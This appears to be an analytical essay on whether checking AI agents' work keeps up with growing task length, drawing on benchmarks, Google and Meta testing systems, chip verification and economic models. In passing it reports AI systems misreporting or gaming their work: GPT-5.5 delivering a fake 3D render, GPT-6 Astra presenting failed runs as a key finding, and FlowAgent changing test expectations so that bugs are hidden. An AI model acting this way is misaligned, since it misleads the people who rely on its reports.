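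Precision can be much higher when minor mistakes count. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a GPT-5-based checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, or 83%, though most were minor. A journal checking whether a paper's main result holds would still have to pick out the few findings that affect it.

Every paper in *SPOT* contains a serious error, but most papers submitted to a journal probably don't. A journal would therefore get an even larger share of false alarms than the benchmark suggests. Mathematicians could avoid this problem by proving their results in Lean, but Lean can't prove what happened in an experiment.

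### When every sentence is true

The shop's returns did fall from 500 to 400 after the new photos went online. But suppose monthly orders also fell, from 5,000 to 3,200. The return rate would then have risen from 10% to 12.5%, so the photos may have made things worse. Every claim in the agent's sentence passes the check, but a manager who reads it will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

A checker that goes through the claims in a report won't find the mistake, because it is an omission. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells AI training data, has a more realistic example. A homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly concluded that she would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break on either date. It didn't mention that she would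 stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she needed another buyer.

VeriHarness looks for omissions by comparing the work with the task description, which catches a missing section that the client asked for. The homeowner didn't ask about a deadline, so finding that omission would require knowing the tax rules and considering a delayed sale. An experienced tax adviser could add this question to a checklist once and use it for every later client. Checklists work less well for a research question nobody has asked before.

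The number of possible omissions also doesn't depend much on the length of the report. A one-page summary can leave out more than a hundred-page study of the same subject does. This makes it hard to predict how the work of finding omissions grows, but gives no reason to expect that checking more sentences will be enough.

Reports can also mislead by being selective about which true statements they include. *DeepTRACE* found that AI search engines and research agents often gave one-sided answers on debated topics. Each citation in such an answer could be accurate, so to judge whether the selection is fair, someone has to know what the other side would have cited.

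Rerunning an analysis doesn't reveal a badly chosen method either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that repeated the experiment with the same settings could get the same 22% and confirm the figure, so it would also need to investigate why the runs had failed.

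### Work that people still grade

Epoch AI tests models on the kind of work its staff do, such as planning research, analysing data, designing graphics and writing short articles. In October 2026, the tests covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that depend on judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made one that was too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart.

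Tests of newer models in November led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make them unreliable graders of these tasks.

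Despite this result, AI can do some of Epoch's work. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a task on making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failures on the rest.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

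AI systems have become better at this work, but human graders are still needed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a fake 3D render, which could be exposed only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. A judge that can't reliably operate the 3D software won't do that. The paper also cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, where an automatic grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

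Better agents can still reduce the time people spend checking for each accepted project, even if checking methods don't improve. At a success rate of 2.5%, a client would have to review 40 projects on average to find one worth accepting. At 41.3%, the average falls to between two and three. But this assumes each review takes as long as before, and a convincing fake takes longer to detect than a file that won't open.

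## What has automation done to checking costs in industry?

Google, Meta and Microsoft automated much of their software checking long before AI agents wrote code, and chip designers have used automated checks for decades. Their products and checks have grown together over that time, so their experience is better evidence about long-run costs than an experiment on a few hundred tasks.

### Changes multiplied by tests

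Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository, so a developer who changes a shared library can break programs they don't know about. Google's Test Automation Platform, TAP, traces code dependencies to find every test that a change could affect. When TAP launched in 2009, it ran those tests separately for each change. But Google's developers were submitting a growing number of changes and writing a growing number of tests. If there were twice as many changes and each affected twice as many tests, TAP would need four times as much computing.

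*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2012 Google was running low on machines for TAP, its testing platform. Google responded by testing changes in batches, as *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes. At busy times, TAP collected changes for about 45 minutes and then ran each affected test once on the latest version, so a test affected by ten changes ran once instead of ten times.

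In October 2017, Google's developers made 900,000 changes, and the company had 4 million test targets (tests or groups of tests that TAP runs as a unit). Running every target on every change would have taken 3.6 trillion runs. Running only the targets that depended on the changed code reduced this to 16 billion, and batching reduced it further. TAP still needed about 150 million test runs a day, or roughly 1,700 per change at about one change per second. Some developers waited up to nine hours for results.

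Most of those runs found nothing new. In a month of data on 5.5 million targets, only 1.23% detected that a developer had broken or fixed something. Google therefore trained a model to predict which targets are likely to fail, using easily obtained information such as a target's recent failures and its distance from the changed files. Running the 25% of targets that the model ranks highest finds 85% of the changes that break something, compared with 56% for a random quarter. Google runs these selections about every 20 minutes, which cut the median time to detect a breakage from 107 minutes to 37.

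Other companies have had similar success. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Russian company T-Technologies runs only 15% of its tests and still detects over 95% of failures.

Google's selected tests catch 85% of breakages, so it still has to run the full set to find the other 15%. Kondareddy and colleagues report that without measures like test selection, Google's demand for testing would grow by a double-digit percentage every year. Growth of 15% a year, for example, would double demand in five years.

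### Tests that fail at random

A *flaky* test can pass and fail on the same code, for example because a server sometimes responds too slowly. In 2016 Google reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky, and that new flaky tests appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

Flakiness makes false alarms more common as test suites grow. Suppose each test fails at random once in 10,000 runs. A correct change that triggers 1,000 tests then has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that triggers 10,000 has a 63% chance. To keep false alarms per change steady, a team has to make its tests more reliable as it adds more.

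Large tests are the most likely to be flaky. Trunk, which sells a tool for dealing with flaky tests, quotes Google's Jeff Listfield as saying that 0.5% of small tests were flaky over a week, compared with 14% of large ones. Large tests run many parts of a program together, so they can catch mistakes between parts that work separately, and a long task needs more of them.

Google handles much of the problem with extra machine time. When a test starts failing, a program reruns it on several versions of the code to find the change responsible, taking into account how often the test has been flaky. People checked more than 250 of its conclusions by hand and found five wrong. Google can therefore undo many harmful changes automatically, but only when a change breaks at least ten targets, because a single failure is too weak as evidence.

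### Warnings that developers act on

Every additional checker can add false alarms. Meta's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that a single change can produce hundreds of signals from tests, analysers and other tools. If 300 checkers each raise a false alarm on 1% of changes, the average change gets three.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to get Google's developers to act on warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few developers used. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, 44% led to bug reports but only 16% were fixed. Many were correct but not important enough to act on. Google then showed the warnings during code review, but false alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool.

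Meta had more success with that last approach. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes Infer, which looks for crashes and other errors in Meta's apps and servers. At first Infer ran overnight, and its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the engineers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost none of those engineers did. Meta then had Infer comment on changes during code review, using the same analysis with the same false-alarm rate, and engineers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

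Meta's engineers explained that a warning about old code interrupts their current work and may concern code they have never worked on. During review, they still have the change in mind and can deal with a warning quickly. A warning therefore takes less human time if it arrives early, even if the checker is no more accurate.

Google now strictly limits false or ignored warnings from its automated code checks. A check that stops code from compiling must never reject correct code. For a check that posts comments during code review, at most 10% of warnings can be *effective false positives*, meaning warnings that developers do nothing about, even if they are correct. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and if too many do, Google switches the analyser off until its author improves it.

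In January 2018, Google's analysers checked about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers asked authors to fix a reported issue more than 5,000 times, and people clicked "Not useful" 250 times. That is one complaint per 200 changes, although developers can also ignore a bad warning without clicking.

These rules keep human time low, but neither they nor fix rates measure recall. Infer has a high fix rate, but it missed most of the known security flaws in the large test of static analysers. Meta has better evidence for Zoncolan, its analyser for security and privacy problems. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than manual reviews or outside researchers found.

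Machine time was manageable too. Zoncolan could analyse 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes, and Infer took about 15 minutes per change. Infer is fast because it writes a short summary of each function, such as "this may return nothing", and reuses it wherever the program calls that function, so it doesn't have to reanalyse the whole program after every change.

Microsoft also had to reduce false alarms before it could make an analyser compulsory. Its Static Driver Verifier checks device drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware, against fixed rules for how a driver may use the system. A new version reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of drivers, and Microsoft made the tool a required check for Windows 7 drivers. People write each rule once, and the tool can apply it to any number of drivers.

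### Spending machine time to find bugs

Microsoft's fuzzer SAGE runs a program on a sample file, records the decisions the program makes about the file's contents, and calculates changes to the file that would lead to different decisions. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar (2012), in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, report that SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during Windows 7's development. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, after other fuzzers and static analysis had missed those bugs.

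SAGE used over 400 machine-years between 2007 and 2012. At an assumed price of ten cents per machine-hour, that would cost about $350,000. A single security patch for a billion PCs can cost millions, so SAGE probably saved money, even counting the time people spent investigating its findings.

Mutation testing, which plants faults to see whether tests notice them, was harder to use at this scale. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) explains that traditional tools create so many faulty versions that they can overwhelm a company's test machines. Meta's ACH system uses language models to create fewer, more relevant faults. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it works:

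1. Engineers describe a concern, such as an earlier bug that exposed private data.
2. A model plants a similar fault in another piece of code.
3. If the existing tests still pass, a model checks whether the fault really changes what the code does.
4. A model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. ACH keeps only tests that run reliably and catch the fault.

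In late 2024 Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in its Android apps and got 571 new tests. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Almost half of the 571 tests didn't run any lines that existing tests had missed, so a tool that kept only tests that add coverage would have discarded them.

Someone has to maintain tests like these as the code changes. Meta (2026) writes that agents change code so fast that the work of maintaining tests and handling false alarms is reaching "breaking point". Meta's newer system therefore writes tests for a single change and discards them afterwards. A model infers what the change is meant to do and what could go wrong, then writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the new code. A failure could be a bug or an intended change, so the change's author gets a simple question, such as whether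 a value that used to be true should now be false.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta sent such questions to 41 engineers in autumn 2025. Eight of the changes had real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Answering took a few minutes at most, so the engineers spent little time per bug. But this leaves out the work of the staff who examined 600 failures by hand to choose which ones to ask about. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI judges can cut this work by about 70%. Writing the tests also takes a lot of computing, so Meta does it overnight and only for high-risk changes.

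### When agents write the changes

AI agents have increased the amount of code that Meta's reviewers have to check. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with agents accounting for over 80% of the increase. The average change submitted by a person also doubled in length. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands waiting for review.

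Meta responded by letting some changes through without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR, first excludes sensitive code. A model trained on past changes then estimates the risk that a change will cause an incident, and an AI reviewer reads the code. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a person. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later undid the changes it merged a third as often as other changes, and those it merged caused incidents at one fiftieth of the usual rate.

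These rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects the safest changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even with no review. RADAR does show that a company can save its reviewers' time by sorting changes by risk. But the AI reviewer treats large structural changes as a risk, so much of the code from a week-long agent task would probably still go to people.

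Google has automated some of the work that follows a failed test. Its FlowAgent reads the failure, tries to repair the code, and shows the developer a fix if the tests then pass. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, report its results since October 2025:

| Stage | Changes |
|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 |
| It found a fix that passed | 421,818 |
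| Developers received the fix | 295,508 |
| They opened it | 65,069 |
| They applied it | 28,554 |

FlowAgent used 643 billion tokens, or about 22.5 million per applied fix. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, each applied fix cost about $23, which could be worth paying if the fix saved a developer 15 minutes. But developers never opened most of the fixes they received.

Passing the tests wasn't a reliable sign of a good fix. In a separate trial, experienced developers judged FlowAgent's fixes appropriate for 131 of 195 failures (67%). FlowAgent can also change a test's expected values, which hides the bug if the test was right. It currently skips changes made by automated tools and changes of more than 1,000 lines, so its results are weak evidence about long agent tasks.

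*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review of AI in software development, describes Microsoft research on training models to write better unit tests, but gives no figures for Microsoft's checking costs.

### Chips have to be right before manufacture

Correcting a design error in a chip can require new masks, which transfer the design onto silicon, and another manufacturing run. This *respin* can take months and cost millions of dollars, whereas a software company can often undo a bad change within hours. Chip engineers therefore simulate the design, test it on special hardware and prove some of its properties before they send it to the factory.

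The best-known measure of how well chip verification works is *first-silicon success*, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. Siemens reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that it fell from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026, based on a survey it runs with Wilson Research Group. Siemens sells chip verification tools, so it benefits if customers think verification has become harder.

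If each survey had about 320 answers, the drop would be four times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance alone. In 2026, 320 of the 604 participants worked on chips with a fixed design, and the other 284 worked on FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. But the kind of project has also changed. In its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Siemens notes particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips. In 2024, Siemens also changed how it recruits participants, so comparisons with earlier surveys are less reliable.

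Even with this automation, verification takes about half of project time, and most projects are behind schedule. The time figure is the closest either industry comes to measuring checking as a share of the work. That share could stay at one half while verification cost rises, because more respins mean larger losses.

For most of the past 20 years, better tools seem to have kept up with more complex chips. Siemens, in *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), writes that first-silicon success stayed fairly stable over that time. Siemens thinks the nature of the problem has since changed, because modern chips combine many processors with software, security features and power controls. The finished product can fail even when each part passes its own checks, as with the shop's pricing and payment functions. The survey can't establish that this caused the drop, and Siemens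 doesn't claim that it did.

AI hasn't prevented the decline, but few teams use it throughout their work. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9% described it as broadly integrated. We can't tell from the survey whether success would have fallen further without AI.

### Cheaper checks, and more of them

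Automation made individual checks far cheaper in both industries, and companies then ran many more of them. Google's computers could run 1,700 tests for every change, which nobody would pay people to do. Total computing costs can therefore rise even as each check gets cheaper. For example, the total doubles if each check costs a tenth as much but a product needs 20 times as many.

Google and Meta publish how many warnings developers act on and how long a tool takes to run, but not how many hours people spend checking a given amount of software, so we can't tell whether automation kept human checking at a constant share of the work. Meta's growing review queue suggests that automation had not fully kept up by 2026.

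Products also became more ambitious, partly because better checking made that possible. A chip from 2006 would probably be much cheaper to verify with today's tools, but no company has reason to repeat the work and publish the savings. These figures may therefore understate how much automation reduced the cost of checking a fixed product. But longer AI tasks usually involve more ambitious products too, so the growth in the number of checks still matters for the cost of delegating them.

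## Does checking improve as fast as AI task length grows?

If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold a year:

2^(365/131) ≈ 6.9

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check an agent's work on a one-hour task. A year later the agent takes on seven-hour tasks, and a year after that 49-hour tasks. To keep each check at ten minutes, the person has to check seven times as much AI work per hour every year. If better tools only double that rate each year, the check takes 35 minutes after one year and about two hours after two. If the tools don't improve at all, it takes more than eight hours after two years.

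The target is uncertain. The confidence interval around the 131-day doubling time corresponds to growth of roughly five- to elevenfold a year, and METR's estimate for models released since 2024 is a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. The target also applies only to people who always delegate the longest tasks that agents can manage.

No published series seems to track how much AI work a person using each year's best tools can check in an hour while catching a fixed share of the errors. The closest data are two scores on CRBugBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 missed 52% of known bugs and Opus 5, released about five months later, missed 28%. If the error rate is steady, the share missed has to halve each time tasks double in length to keep the number of missed errors per task from rising, so this drop nearly keeps pace. But both models reviewed the same code changes, and reviewers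 did worse on larger ones.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has a longer data series, but it measures the quantity of human review rather than its quality. The data cover code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without AI. Reviewers may have found less to criticise, or they may have read less carefully.

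### Checking can be easier than doing

Checking may keep up partly because developers can use the same models to write and review code. A new model that writes better code probably understands code better too, so both abilities can improve with the same release. Rejecting work can also take less searching than producing it, because a reviewer needs to find only one serious fault in a 40-hour project, while the author has to get every part right. Accepting the project is harder, because the reviewer has to be confident that no such fault exists.

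In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) collects examples of tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many attempts, but checking a solution takes one pass. Writing a website like Instagram takes a team years, and Wei thinks anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Wei is too optimistic about websites. A casual visitor to a shop's website, for example, wouldn't notice that customers can open one another's invoices.

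Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Chip design seems to be similar, since verification takes about half of project time. Some tasks take much longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

People can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a test suite, as Bun's developers had done long before the port. But human time per task can still grow even if checking is much faster than doing the work. If checking always takes a tenth as long as the work, a task that takes seven times as long to do also takes seven times as long to check.

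A 25-by-25 Sudoku grid has about eight times as many cells as a 9-by-9 grid, so checking a solution takes about eight times as long, while finding one can take far longer than that. Much software doesn't become easier to check relative to the work of writing it, because a larger program mostly does more things, and each of them needs its own check.

### Do models get better at checking themselves?

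Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models gain from checking their own answers. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored every one, and the researchers kept the answers with high scores. They defined the *generation-verification gap* as:

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers

If 60% of all answers and 70% of the kept ones are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the share of all answers that are wrong, here 40%, which gives 25%.

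On maths problems, the relative gap grew with the computing used for pretraining, the main stage of a model's training, though only with some ways of scoring. Song and colleagues think each tenfold increase in computing may add the same number of percentage points to the gap. That improvement could be slow compared with a task length that multiplies by seven every year.

The gap was close to zero on trivia questions. The largest model tested answered 41% correctly, and checking its answers raised that by less than one point. One possible explanation is that a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the result may depend on how well the training data covered the facts.

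An easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out. Song and colleagues also tested models on small sudokus, and only the largest improved by checking their solutions. Accuracy for one of them rose from 9% to 26%.

When Song and colleagues kept the same checker but changed the model that wrote the answers, the gap shrank as the writing model became more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar and large effect with 15 models that judged one another's answers. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

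In practice the checker improves too, but Zhou and colleagues found that this helps least on hard problems, where it matters most. On hard maths problems, accuracy soon levelled off at about 65% as checkers became more capable, when guessing would give 50%. One reason is that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. In 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake. A checker that works this way has to be able to do the task, so it no longer benefits from checking being easier than solving.

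Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the problems are short. But a newer system, OpenAI's code reviewer, had similar trouble. It found a smaller share of known issues in AI-written code than in human-written code.

Teams can also spend more machine time on checking. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces Weaver, which combines the judgements of many weak checkers to choose among a model's answers. The paper uses "gap" to mean the accuracy lost when the checkers fail to pick a correct answer that is there. With models of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Weaver came within 1.6% of the accuracy of 70-billion-parameter models choosing by majority vote. It can't help if every answer is wrong, and pooling code reviews has brought much smaller gains.

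### Progress is fastest where checking is cheap

Wei's main claim, which he calls verifier's law, is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when checks take seconds, can run on many solutions at once, and give scores that track quality closely and rank solutions from better to worse. If this is right, AI task length grows fastest on work that people can already check easily, and the sevenfold figure may not apply to other work.

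Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, supports this with estimates for software engineering (SWE). It estimates that the 50% time horizon on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. That would be between a month and several years of human work, although the horizon for 90% success is much shorter.

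Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that when work takes little effort to check, companies can use the check to train a model and an agent can use it while working. The agent can write tests, see what fails and keep improving its program, so an occasional bad decision does little lasting harm.

Redwood Research had AI agents work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work after a person spent one to two hours writing guidance, much of it reusable. But the code was poor, the programs had bugs and missing features, and a person sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going.

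Judgement, such as knowing which of two designs will cause trouble later, is improving much more slowly. Redwood Research suspects that judgement depends mainly on pretraining, which it thinks advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. As a rough illustration, if METR's horizon grew sevenfold a year, an ability that took two to three times as long to double would grow 1.9- to 2.6-fold. Reviewers whose judgement improved at that rate would fall behind task length by a factor of about three every year.

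METR reports a similar pattern in its review of March to June 2026. Agents completed projects of days or weeks where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding programs, finding vulnerabilities and optimising code. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Success at such tasks is often hard to check, but METR doesn't say that this is why the agents struggled.

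Attempts to find the cause within METR's own tasks have been less successful. In one analysis, GPT-5.4 rated the tasks on about 25 properties, including whether an agent could check its own score with little effort. The analyst then tested whether these ratings explained why four models did better or worse on a task than its length would predict. Ease of checking made no clear difference. The only property with a significant effect was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures. However, METR selects tasks that a program can score, so its suite contains little of the work that takes the most effort to check.

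If AI improves more slowly on work that is hard to check, checking that work doesn't have to improve as fast to keep up. This only helps if people wait to delegate such work until AI can do it well. An agent that can't yet write a good business strategy will still produce a long, plausible one when asked.

### An economic model of unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why companies might use such work without checking it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In their model, AI does tasks ever more cheaply, while checking depends on scarce experts:

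cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. If computing power grows sevenfold and nothing else changes, the cost to automate falls to a seventh and the cost to verify stays the same. Experts with more experience judge work faster, but checking doesn't get cheaper if their wages rise in proportion.

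A company automates a task if AI does it for less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify the work if the check costs less than a set budget. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can take over 60 and the company can afford to check 45. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, 15 tasks, the *measurability gap*. More than 15 tasks can go unchecked, however. If only 35 of the 45 checkable tasks are among the 60, a company that automates all 60 leaves 25 unchecked.

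Companies have a reason to do this because they keep the savings, while customers and others bear part of the harm. Competition adds to the pressure. The model also predicts that checkers will become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over.

The model assumes that checking stays human partly by definition, because any check that people make measurable, such as a unit test, is reclassified as execution. Bun's test suite therefore wouldn't count as verification, although it replaced most of the reading. Since only human work counts as verification, the model can't be used to measure how much human time automation saves. The formula also leaves out the amount of work to be checked, so a one-hour task and a 40-hour task have the same verification cost if their feedback delays are equal.

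Catalini and colleagues accept that tools could shorten the delay by helping experts see what an agent did. They are more sceptical of using AI to check AI, because shared blind spots could create false confidence. The evidence on correlated errors supports this worry, but such errors don't make AI review worthless.

AI agents now do much of the checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. People often took part by directing the agents rather than evaluating the code independently.

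### What happened when developers doubled their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

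Reviewing changed at least as much as writing:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Based on the shares in the table, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, little more than the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, so comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Even so, these figures provide no evidence that each reviewer could examine much more code in depth.

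The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly, which is encouraging because a sharp drop in quality should have forced developers to undo more of their work. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and they may repair a bug without undoing the change that caused it. A steady share of undone changes can therefore hide security flaws, slow deterioration and bugs that nobody has found. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they can't say what would have happened without the AI reviewers.

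The study also provides little evidence about very long tasks. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, far less than the sevenfold annual growth in task length. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

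AI review doesn't seem to fully relieve reviewers elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that it removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. In its survey, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, so comparing teams with and without it can't show whether it helps.

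### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what happened next. The table gives the combined effect of code-completion tools, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently.

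| Output | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Dividing the first row by the last gives roughly 13 times as much code per release. Some of that code may never reach users, but the increase is still a sign of how much more there could be to check.

Demirer and colleagues think human work between writing and releasing limits the gains, much as patching now lags behind the discovery of security flaws. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code and effort both start at 1 and have equal weight, the output of one stage is:

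output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code without adding effort then raises output by about 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but there is a limit with any weights.

This is consistent with checking being the bottleneck, but the study doesn't measure how long people spend checking. Developers also have to decide what to build, agree on designs and prepare releases, and any of these could delay them. Some may have used AI for experiments they never meant to release.

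Demand could also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users are slow to find them. If the apps are poor, faster approval would only add more apps that few people want.
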